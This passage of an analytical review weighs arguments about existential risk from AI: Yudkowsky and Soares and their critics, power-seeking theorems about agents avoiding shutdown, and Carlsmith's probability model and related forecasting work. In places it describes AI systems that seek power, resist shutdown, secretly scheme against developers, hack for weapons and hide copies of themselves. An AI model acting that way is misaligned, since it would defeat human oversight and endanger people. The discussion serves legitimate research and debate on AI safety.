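Barnett and colleagues attack particular premises. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the premise about choosing goals by comparing training with evolution, which favored people who had children and produced people who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can select only genes, which contain nothing an organism learns during its life, while training directly adjusts every number in a neural network. They think training is more like a person's upbringing, and that someone raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too.

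They also dispute a premise missing from the list above, that engineers get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to kill everyone, and that their methods must then work the first time on one that could. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between, when AI systems, like Microsoft, are hard to shut down but can't take over the world. Kraus likewise finds that the book doesn't explain why there should be a clean break between the weak systems and the strong ones.

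Yudkowsky and Soares reply that slow progress wouldn't help, by analogy with captive dragons that will burn their owners once fully grown, however fast they grow. This reply suggests that the argument needs the claim that the behavior of weaker systems is a poor guide to the behavior of stronger ones, and doesn't need a sudden jump in ability. The dragon analogy doesn't support that claim, though gradual progress alone wouldn't refute it.

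Barnett and colleagues' more serious complaint is that the book's theory makes no testable predictions about present AI systems. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that some dangerous behavior may not appear until systems are very capable, and that asking for empirical evidence against a logical argument is "silly". An argument's validity can be checked without an experiment, but whether training gives an AI the goals its developers intended is a factual question. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that has passed some test, but they don't demand to see an unfriendly superintelligence.

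### The skeptics' premises

Swoboda and colleagues gave the same treatment to three arguments that appear often in the media. All three have premises that are easy to dispute once someone writes them down. The distraction argument is roughly:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to future AI.
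2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

The argument depends on the if-then claim, which is plausible only if attention to one problem comes at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues answer that concern about extinction can also increase interest in present harms. They also find little evidence for the effects listed in the first premise. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills about deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. They allow that there may be some distraction. Their wording of the first premise is a little hard on the critics, because it makes the premise false if even one of the listed effects is missing, and a critic might need only one of them.

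A larger problem is that the conclusion is about the effects of *talking* about existential risk. It could be true even if AI is about to kill everyone, so it doesn't contradict any of the arguments above.

The argument from human frailty, slightly shortened, is:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailties such as carelessness, ignorance and malice.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing those frailties.
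3. People have other good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. If all this is true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.
5. Therefore, there is little need to spend much on such scenarios.

The fourth premise is the weak point here, because a measure can reduce a risk and be worth taking for other reasons without reducing the risk *enough*. Swoboda and colleagues also question the first premise, since researchers who each act responsibly might together produce something dangerous. A defender can reply that poor coordination is a frailty too. But if every mistake counts as a frailty, the premise is true of all technology and gives no guidance. To find out which frailties matter, people may have to study the takeover scenarios that, according to the argument, they should neglect.

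The checkpoints argument is:

1. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would pass several checkpoints, such as deciding whether to build it, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give it access to weapons, and whether to leave it switched on.
2. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
3. Therefore, people can prevent the threat.

This depends on each checkpoint offering a real opportunity. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that there would be one after a superintelligence exists, because it could make money on financial markets, get weapons by hacking and hide copies of itself. They think the decision whether to build it is a more promising checkpoint, but people would have to recognize the danger and cooperate. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause, no leading lab joined.

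The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because people can fail to do what they are able to do. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that people can still prevent the threat, which is why they propose a treaty. They would agree with the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose answer to the idea of an all-powerful doomsday computer is "don't build one". The disagreement is about how hard it will be to get everyone to follow this advice.

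### What the exercise changed

Some of the flaws were only in the wording. Müller fixed the invalidity he had complained of by rewriting the argument, and its advocates can replace "would be out of control" with "could be" without losing anything they need. Fixing other flaws requires a new claim about the world. AI Impacts' argument needs a reason to think that a minority of bad systems would be enough, and Müller's objection needs a reason to think that a powerful AI would abandon a harmful goal before acting on it.

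Both critics and defenders of the argument made concessions but kept their positions. Müller and Cannon had already written in their paper that they might be wrong and the standard argument might be sound. In the thread, Müller still maintained that nobody had produced a sound one. Häggström granted that the argument would fail if the Moral Realism Tall Order were true, but kept his conclusion. Cappelen and colleagues added a survival story but still think the danger is significant.

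Swoboda and colleagues report that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, changed his mind about AI risk. In 2016 he said that people would notice a dangerous AI and turn it off, and in 2023 he called AI an existential risk. But his new concern was mainly that people would misuse AI, which is compatible with his earlier claim. Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction of the checkpoints argument can't have changed his mind, because they wrote it two years later.

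## What do the theorems about power-seeking AI assume?

Many arguments for AI risk rely on the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all try to gain power, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro conjectured in 2008. For example, a machine built to make paperclips and one built to prove theorems would both do better if they stayed switched on and had more computing power, even if neither had these things as goals in themselves.

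Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are surviving, keeping one's current goals, thinking better, developing better technology and acquiring more resources.

The word "so" hides a gap. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that the case for AI risk needs a stronger claim still. Thorstad finds money useful and works for it, but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The informal thesis therefore runs together three claims:

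- Power would help agents achieve most goals.
- Most agents will pursue power.
- Most agents will pursue so much power that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control.

### Power as a number

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this using a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices. In each state, the agent chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function R assigns each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much less the agent values later rewards.

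A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. It is optimal if no other policy earns a higher discounted total of rewards. V*(s) is the highest total possible from state s. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state by averaging over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. A state has a lot of power if an agent starting there could do well at many goals. Money gives people power in this sense, and being tied up takes it away.

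### A robot with four possible futures

Suppose a robot can shut down or stay on. If it shuts down, it stays off forever. If it stays on, it can choose one of three jobs, which it then does forever. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

The largest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1). So the state where the robot is still on and can choose among three jobs has a power of 3/4, while shutdown has a power of 1/2.

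If the robot gives enough weight to rewards in the distant future, only the four end states matter. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them require staying on, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4. This holds whenever the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. With 99 jobs, the probability would be 99%. But if the robot counts only the next step's reward, it compares the reward for shutting down with the reward for having stayed on, and staying on is optimal with probability 1/2.

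Now suppose developers train the robot to value shutdown, and this works 90% of the time. When it works, shutdown has the highest reward of the four. When it fails, the rewards are random as before. Overall, staying on is optimal with probability 0.1 × 3/4, or 7.5%.

### What the theorem counts

The theorem is still true of the trained robot, because it doesn't depend on how likely any reward function is. It applies to any reward function, or any distribution over reward functions, and covers every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. If one option's long-run outcomes include a copy of all the other's, with only the names of the states swapped, then at least as many reassignments favor the first option as favor the second. So agents maximizing their average reward over time "tend" not to end up in any particular end state. If shutdown is a single end state and there are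 several others, they tend to avoid it.

The distribution for the trained robot has four versions, one for each end state that training could favor. In the three versions that favor a job, staying on is optimal with probability 97.5%. Most versions therefore favor staying on, as the theorem requires, but the developers have built the one that favors shutdown.

Predicting what a real agent will do takes a longer argument:

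1. The agent acts optimally and cares about its average reward over the long run.
2. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent knows which one it is in and what its actions will do.
3. Shutdown is a single end state, and staying on gives access to several others.
4. All reassignments of the rewards are equally likely.
5. Therefore, the agent is more likely to avoid shutdown than to accept it.

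Someone who reads "most reward functions" as "most of the AI systems that people will build" adds the premise that all reassignments are equally likely, which is not part of the theorem.

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that some reassignments may be more likely than others, that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They also showed that their definition of power does not by itself make seeking power optimal. In one small environment, an action leads to a state with more power (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

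They also conjecture, but don't prove, that agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense. Thorstad objects that power in their sense is only the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it too. The theorem doesn't show whether such an agent would take power away from people.

### Shutdown with more rooms

Thorstad also attacks the premise about shutdown. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the robot can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the robot's other choices are still the three jobs, the best of the twelve is in Dreamland with probability 9/12. By the same reasoning used to predict that the robot would resist shutdown, it will now probably choose Dreamland.

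Accepting this result would also give us an easy way to make AI safe. The more natural response is that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathizes with this response, but if it is right, we can no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states. The same doubt applies to the three jobs, because staying on can count as one outcome, three or a million, depending on how finely the modeler divides the future and which differences the agent cares about.

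### If goals really were random

Gallow supposes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random, and asks what it would then do. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to satisfy it, and that it is as likely to like an outcome more than expected as to like it less than expected by the same amount. He also assumes that how much it likes one outcome is no guide to how much it likes another.

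In a single choice between two actions, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. So staying on has no advantage for the robot if chance picks its job. The figure of 3/4 comes from the robot's later choice of job.

Gallow finds three biases. An agent with random desires is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to keep its desires, and to choose actions that allow more choices later. The bias toward keeping desires appears in a simple case. If the agent keeps its present desires, it can choose between a and b, and if it changes them, it will choose a. It compares the better of two outcomes with a single outcome, so if all three values come from the same distribution, it prefers to keep its desires two times out of three. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals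 at all.)

He finds no general bias toward survival or resources. In his example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most complete plans for this game begin by playing, so an agent that has random desires, picks a plan and sticks to it will probably play. A preference for more choices can therefore lead an agent to risk death.

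*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) is more favorable to the thesis. It replaces the Markov decision process and its sums of rewards with an agent that has a utility for each final outcome. Each of the agent's strategies gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent's utilities are random in the sense that no outcome has an advantage, no pattern of utilities is impossible, and the agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes.

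In Tarsney's simplest sense of power, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. A random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose that position and would accept at least a small risk to get it. This partly answers Gallow's complaint that power, defined as the ability to achieve one's ends, is useful only in the trivial sense that free birthday candles are.

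Tarsney also thinks that survival usually increases power, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had died. That is impossible in Gallow's model, where dying and living idly are different outcomes and an agent may prefer either. Gallow distinguishes them because real agents can care about such differences, while Tarsney describes his own assumption as an idealization. Much of their disagreement over survival comes from this choice about what counts as an outcome.

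Most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank the options in all such choices and still predict what random agents will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

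| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Nobody can say which position is more attractive without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

This problem matters less for agents that could get nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever an agent wants. So the thesis is most useful for prediction in the scenario that worries people most, where a single AI system has a good chance of taking over. It is much less useful if AI systems face many rivals and pursuing power has substantial drawbacks. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends order a pizza and would all defer to anyone who suggested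 a topping, so each has absolute power over the order. Tarsney expects more conflict when agents want different things and won't defer, but he leaves the proof to others.

### Goals that come from training

Developers don't draw an AI system's goals at random. Alexander Turner, the lead author of the original theorem, now thinks this makes his early work nearly useless for predicting AI behavior. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his popular explanation of the theorem, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects that the early work gives a false picture of reward. Developers use rewards during training to strengthen some behaviors and weaken others. The trained system need not have reward as its goal, so counting reward functions doesn't show which goals systems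 are likely to have. Turner's later work with Prasad Tadepalli no longer assumes optimal behavior and treats reward more realistically.

One argument is that training will probably produce AI systems that secretly scheme against their developers, because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honesty. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner makes the related objection that a similar count would predict that neural networks memorize their training examples and fail on everything else, since far more functions do that than generalize. In fact, networks often generalize well. A commenter replied that the people best known for such arguments don't endorse the version that counts the functions a network could compute.

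Thorstad illustrates the point about reassigned values with himself as the example. He would rather help an old woman across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of reassigning his values among these options would make him a criminal, but that doesn't mean he was lucky to avoid becoming one, because his upbringing made criminal values unlikely.

The training failures that Thorstad describes support part of this. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected the keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Another, which was supposed to minimize the number of tomatoes that looked dry, put a bucket over its head. These goals were wrong, but they were much closer to the task than a random draw would be. But an agent with a slightly wrong goal may still find power useful, so being close to the task doesn't guarantee safety.

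His evidence from a language model is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumors to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model can recognize a bad plan when someone describes it, but not what an agent would do in the middle of a long task, with a real opportunity to gain power and nobody pointing out the moral problem.

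People who still accept the premise can drop the claim that goals are random. In the version of the argument that Tarsney sets out, power is useful for most goals, high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and developers can't easily confirm before release that training has removed the tendency to seek power. Developers therefore shouldn't be extremely confident that it has. Tarsney doesn't defend the claim about training, and says it is unclear whether alignment will be hard. But he notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry.

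This version still has to show how much power such an agent would want. Cappelen and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, compare AI systems to states, which seek power but don't usually destroy all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people who live in those countries.

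## Do probability models of AI risk clarify the dispute?

The theorems about power do not establish how likely real AI systems are to seek dangerous amounts of it, or how likely they are to succeed. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, presents the best-known probability model of AI risk, which estimates both probabilities.

### Six premises and a product

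The model uses the chain rule of probability. For three claims, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Each factor is the probability of one claim given that all the earlier ones are true, so the claims don't have to be independent. Carlsmith applies the rule to six claims about what will happen by 2070 involving what he calls APS systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people.

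| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
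| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each number. He puts premise 3 at only 40% because training that penalizes visible power-seeking might help a lot, and because ordinary testing should reveal many problems before release. For premise 5, he notes that a trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far from the defeat of humanity, but he thinks a world that had already allowed that much damage would be in serious trouble.

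He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but his note about the change doesn't update the probabilities of the individual premises. He asks readers to treat the numbers as tentative. His central estimate varies between about 1% and 10% with his mood, and his totals range from about 1% with low guesses for every premise to about 40% with high ones.

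Readers can replace any number they disagree with. For example, someone who is certain of premise 1 and accepts the rest gets 7.9%.

### Which premise matters most?

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen reviewers for their own probabilities. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Nine of them gave a probability for every premise, so a reader can substitute a reviewer's probability for one premise at a time and leave the others at Carlsmith's values.

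| Premise | Carlsmith | Lowest and highest reviewer | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | 65% | 25% and 90% | 2.0% to 7.1% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 20% and 90% | 1.3% to 5.8% |
| 3. Difficulty of alignment | 40% | 0.1% and 80% | 0.01% to 10.3% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 10% and 90% | 0.8% to 7.1% |
| 5. Loss of human power | 40% | 0.5% and 95% | 0.06% to 12.2% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 50% and 98% | 2.7% to 5.3% |

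Premise 5 has the widest range of estimates and premise 3 the next widest, but Thorstad gave the lowest number for both. He put premise 5 at 0.5% and premise 3 at 0.1%, and his later paper on instrumental convergence explains why he thinks the case for power-seeking is so weak. But for most of the nine reviewers, using their number for premise 3 or premise 5 alone changes the total by a factor of about two or more. For each of the other premises, the typical factor is 1.4 or less. So the reviewers disagree mainly about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could stop unsafe ones.

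Small differences in the total can hide such disagreements or exaggerate them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put in his own numbers before seeing Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later revised to about 4%. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's 5% was tiny compared with everyone's uncertainty.

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Their median answers were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. They gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and these multiply to 42%, twice his figure. But they expected people to cope with the problems that followed, and their answers for the last three premises multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%.

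Anyone who heard only the final estimates, 1% and 5%, might have guessed that the superforecasters doubted that powerful AI was coming or that alignment was hard. The model shows that a debate about either would have missed the point. It also shows that part of the gap isn't about forecasting at all, because premise 6 asks how bad it would be for AI systems to run the world, which is largely an ethical question. (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a more direct search for what divides such groups.)

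### Does a long chain push the number down?

Yudkowsky named the "multiple-stage fallacy", the mistake of splitting a claim into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and concluding from the small product that the claim is unlikely. Carlsmith lists three ways this can go wrong:

- People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have turned out true.
- They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability.
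- The conclusion may be true even if some of the premises are false.

The first mistake can be very large. Suppose six claims each have a 50% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or 1.6%. Now suppose they have a common cause. In a "hard" world, where AI is difficult to control, each claim has a 90% chance of being true, and in an "easy" world each has a 10% chance. The two worlds are equally likely, so each claim on its own still has a 50% chance. But the chance that all six are true is now

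½ × 0.9<sup>6</sup> + ½ × 0.1<sup>6</sup> ≈ 26.6%

This is 17 times as high as the 1.6% someone gets by leaving every claim after the first at 50%. The chain rule gives the right answer if people use it properly. Once the first claim turns out true, we are probably in the hard world, so the second claim has an 82% chance, the third 89%, and the rest about 90% each.

Reluctance to assign high probabilities also compounds over many premises. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can't give a chain of ten premises more than 35%, even if all ten are obvious.

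In *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'*, Soares (2021) raises this worry and argues that the report should have treated survival, not catastrophe, as the outcome that requires many things to happen. He gives 85% to premise 1, 95% to something like premise 3, and 95% to catastrophe if both are true, which multiply to about 77%. He expects governments and companies to respond so badly that they would fail even if alignment were not very hard. He also doubts that accidents would prompt people to act in time, because few AI systems would be strong enough to do enormous damage and still weak enough for people to stop.

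Carlsmith responds to the worry about stages in an appendix, where he gives a shorter version of his argument. He assigns 65% to premise 1, 35% to the claim that alignment is much harder than building tempting but unsafe systems, and 20% to catastrophe given both. The product is again about 5%. He also restates the premises as ways in which things could turn out fine, and gets a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He admits that these checks don't prove much, since he was already used to thinking in six premises. But he points out that a short argument can hide steps, and that some outcomes do require many things to happen.

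The shorter version makes Carlsmith easier to compare with Soares, because both now have three premises. They are fairly close on the first, which Carlsmith puts at 65% and Soares at 85%. Carlsmith gives the second 35% and the third 20%, while Soares gives both 95%. The number of premises therefore can't account for most of the gap between Carlsmith's total of 5% and Soares's 77%. They disagree about how hard alignment is and whether societies learn from accidents. Carlsmith thinks frightening failures could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, and mentions that some countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents.

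A reader of *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* raised a simpler objection, that an estimate of 5% means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the reader called "an awful lot of confidence". Whether it is too much depends on what someone expects by default. Someone who expects disaster will want strong reasons to believe it will be avoided, while someone who thinks disaster would take an unusual series of failures will want strong reasons to expect all of them.

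People can also make the opposite mistake and believe a long story too readily. Adding detail to a story can only lower its probability, yet it often makes the story more convincing. Carlsmith worries about this because his scenario feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also notes that most of the people he discusses AI risk with are his friends and colleagues, who are far more concerned about it than people in general. Writing out the steps makes people consider each one, which helps with the pull of a detailed story but does nothing about the influence of a concerned social circle.

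Dependence between steps also matters when the steps are ways to survive. Cappelen and colleagues describe four survival stories and multiply the chances that each one fails. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that for someone with no reason to favor any particular answer, the relations between the stories make destruction more likely than it first seems. For example, if rivalry between companies would both prevent a ban and weaken oversight, the stories that rely on a ban and on oversight would tend to fail together.

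### From a diagram to software

A single chain leaves out most of what people argue about, such as how quickly AI will improve and whether one system could take over alone. In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah diagrammed the main hypotheses in the AI alignment debate and the links between them. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) set out to extend this diagram and turn it into a model that could calculate probabilities.

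The project used Analytica, a program in which users draw a diagram of variables and can attach numbers to them. An arrow from A to B means information about A affects the probability of B, whether or not A causes B. For instance, whether advanced AI will act as an agent affects whether it will try to modify itself or design successors, which affects how fast AI could improve.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project (2022)*, a summary report, covers the routes by which AI might reach human level, possible sudden jumps in ability, and analogies such as human evolution. It also covers learned optimization, in which training produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Other parts of the model cover the effects of safety research and how people could lose control.

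The plan's second stage was to collect probabilities from experts for every part of the map. Software would then draw values at random many thousands of times to estimate, for example, when human-level AI will arrive or how likely a given safety method is to prevent disaster. Funders could have asked whether a research program would still be worth the money if computer chips improved faster than expected. The project never finished this stage for the full map.

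It did build a smaller model, described in *A model based approach to AI existential risk*. The model presents Carlsmith's chain of six premises as an interactive web page with about 150 components. Visitors can adjust the probability of each premise with sliders, use any reviewer's estimates, and combine the result with general considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe. They also have to choose how much weight to give these considerations, which the model provides no way to determine. The builders planned to compare the chain with a model based on Soares's view that survival needs many things to go right, but they had only the Carlsmith model.

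Discussing the model revealed problems in its premises that multiplying their probabilities does not. At a workshop reported in the comments on *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, participants noticed that premise 3 can be true in very different worlds. In some, careful developers have already deployed safe APS systems that help defend everyone, and in others no such systems exist. To assign a probability to premise 4, a forecaster has to estimate the damage in each of these worlds and average the results, which hardly anyone does. Two people who both give premise 4 a probability of 65% may therefore be thinking of different futures. Participants also thought that a trillion dollars of damage was an odd milestone for a quiet takeover through persuasion and lawful business.

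People who build these models hope they can bring opponents together, and cite a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off the coast of California. They say a model helped 20 of 22 organizations agree on a plan, which the state then made law. That case is encouraging, but people could inspect the platforms and list the options. The builders note that on AI risk, one expert may give a probability of 15% where another gives 80%.

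### Doubts about the probabilities themselves

Because the reviewers disagreed, it may make sense to give each premise a range of probabilities instead of a single number. A forum writer known as Froolow did this with answers from 42 people. Multiplying their average answers gave a risk of 18.7%, but Froolow's headline figure, which takes the spread of answers into account, was 1.6%. Being less sure of the probabilities presumably doesn't lower the risk itself.

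*A model based approach to AI existential risk* explains that adding uncertainty lowers the median of a product of many probabilities but leaves the mean unchanged. Suppose that a catastrophe requires two steps, and that the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If these uncertainties are independent, the product is 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with equal chances. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%, the same as 50% times 50%. The mean is the relevant figure for deciding what to do about the risk, because it is the overall chance of catastrophe.

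The mean does change if the doubts are related. For two uncertain probabilities x and y, with E for the mean and cov for the covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

If the two steps in the example are equally likely to be both 10% or both 90%, the mean of their product is 41%, which is 16 percentage points higher than the product of their means. That difference is the covariance. The web model has the multiple-stage problem too, because it sets the covariance to zero even though its builders think it probably isn't.

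### Letting a language model draw the diagram

Building such models by hand takes a lot of work, so Meyer built AMTAIR, which uses language models to extract them from written arguments. It produces a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each claim has a probability that depends on the claims pointing to it. AMTAIR first extracts the claims and the links between them, so that a person can correct the structure before it adds probabilities. The intermediate text is readable, so people can trace each number back to the original argument.

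In one of Meyer's examples, a writer argues that current methods might achieve alignment, but that economic incentives to neglect safety make technical solutions insufficient. A human reader understands that the second claim limits the first, but AMTAIR may extract them as two separate claims with no link. It does best when words such as "because" and "therefore" mark the steps of an argument. It does worse when the writer leaves steps for readers to fill in, and hidden premises are usually among those steps.

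Meyer replies that the realistic alternative is no formal model at all, since people rarely take the time to make one. Failures can also be informative, because AMTAIR often stumbles where the original text really is unclear about whether one claim supports another. These are sensible points, but the results so far are thin. Meyer recommends testing the system with circular arguments, contradictions and misleading texts, and describes what such tests would probably find, but leaves empirical validation to future work. The suggestion that formal models already lead to better judgments than intuition therefore has little behind it. (Trials in which people build Bayesian networks together are better evidence on that question.)

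A missing link in a Bayesian network is also harder to notice than a missing sentence, because the software still produces a number. If AMTAIR left out the common cause in the six-claim example, it would report 1.6% instead of 26.6%, with no sign of the error.

### Do people's numbers fit together?

All these models need probabilities from people, whose answers often depend on how the question is worded. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The forecast that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply reached 50% only in 2116. An occupation seems to be just a set of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it is 69 years later. Different researchers answered the two questions, so the survey doesn't show that any one of them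 held both views. But a model that takes its first premise from this survey could be off by decades depending on which question its builder picked.

Estimates of the chance of extinction can vary even more. In research that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people who answered with a percentage gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Neither group's answer looks like a settled belief that a model could safely use.

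Sometimes the number measures something different from what readers have in mind. In 2025 the same institute asked forecasters what share of its panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress best matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, and the institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that someone could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", and the institute corrected its wording.

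A coherence check tests whether a set of forecasts obeys the laws of probability, so researchers can run one now on forecasts about 2070. It can compare a claim with its opposite, an event with a broader event that includes it, or a chain of premises with a direct estimate of the conclusion.

Someone whose probabilities fail the check can be sure to lose money on bets that are fair by their own probabilities. Suppose they give a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047, but only a 20% chance that machines will do so at every occupation, and agree that the first would bring about the second. An opponent sells them, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim about tasks comes true, and buys from them, for 20 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim about occupations does. Whenever the opponent has to pay out on the first ticket, the second pays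 the opponent just as much, so the opponent makes at least 30 cents whatever happens.

The reviews of Carlsmith's report allow a similar check. Daniel Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The two figures can be consistent, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. He would then need to assign about 21 percentage points to other routes to disaster, and a critic can ask what those routes are.

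The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2%, while their overall estimate was 1%. This check is less informative for a group, because the group's medians can be inconsistent even if each member's answers are consistent. Suppose three people give two successive steps probabilities of 90% and 20%, 20% and 90%, and 20% and 20%. Their totals are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. But the median for each step is 20%, and those medians multiply to 4%. To find real inconsistencies, an analyst has to check each person's answers separately.

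Some estimates also seem contradictory only because they cover different periods. The superforecasters' 1% risk covers only the years to 2070. They gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Those figures imply a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200, which is consistent with the 1% because it covers a longer period.

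Forecasting software now includes steps of this general kind. *AIA Forecaster* (Stadie, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several AI agents search the news and forecast the same event, and a supervising agent reconciles their answers. A statistical correction then adjusts for known biases of language models. The system did as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standard test. However, reconciling forecasts of one event is a narrower task than checking whether forecasts of different events are consistent, which a chain like Carlsmith's requires. The statistical correction also relies on past questions with known answers, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to learn from.

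## Where do people who disagree about AI risk part ways?

Carlsmith's reviewers all answered the same questions, and they disagreed mostly about two of his six premises. People who argue about AI in public rarely answer the same questions. Two groups of researchers have tried to find where these people disagree. One used language models to compare what opponents had said on a podcast, and the other paid opponents to argue with each other for eight weeks.

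### Five kinds of premise

Koçak and colleagues analyzed nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models separately summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then extracted the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. At each step, a third model compared the two versions and produced the final one. This yielded 1,943 conclusions, 76% of which relied on at least one hidden premise.

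The models also sorted the premises into five types. The table shows how common each type was in opposing arguments about existential risk, and what share of the root disagreements it accounted for.

| Type | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (what brings about what) | A personal AI assistant will block persuasive attacks before they reach its owner | 28.6% | 40.1% |
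| Forecast (what will be so) | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual (what is or was so) | Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely | 38.6% | 19.0% |
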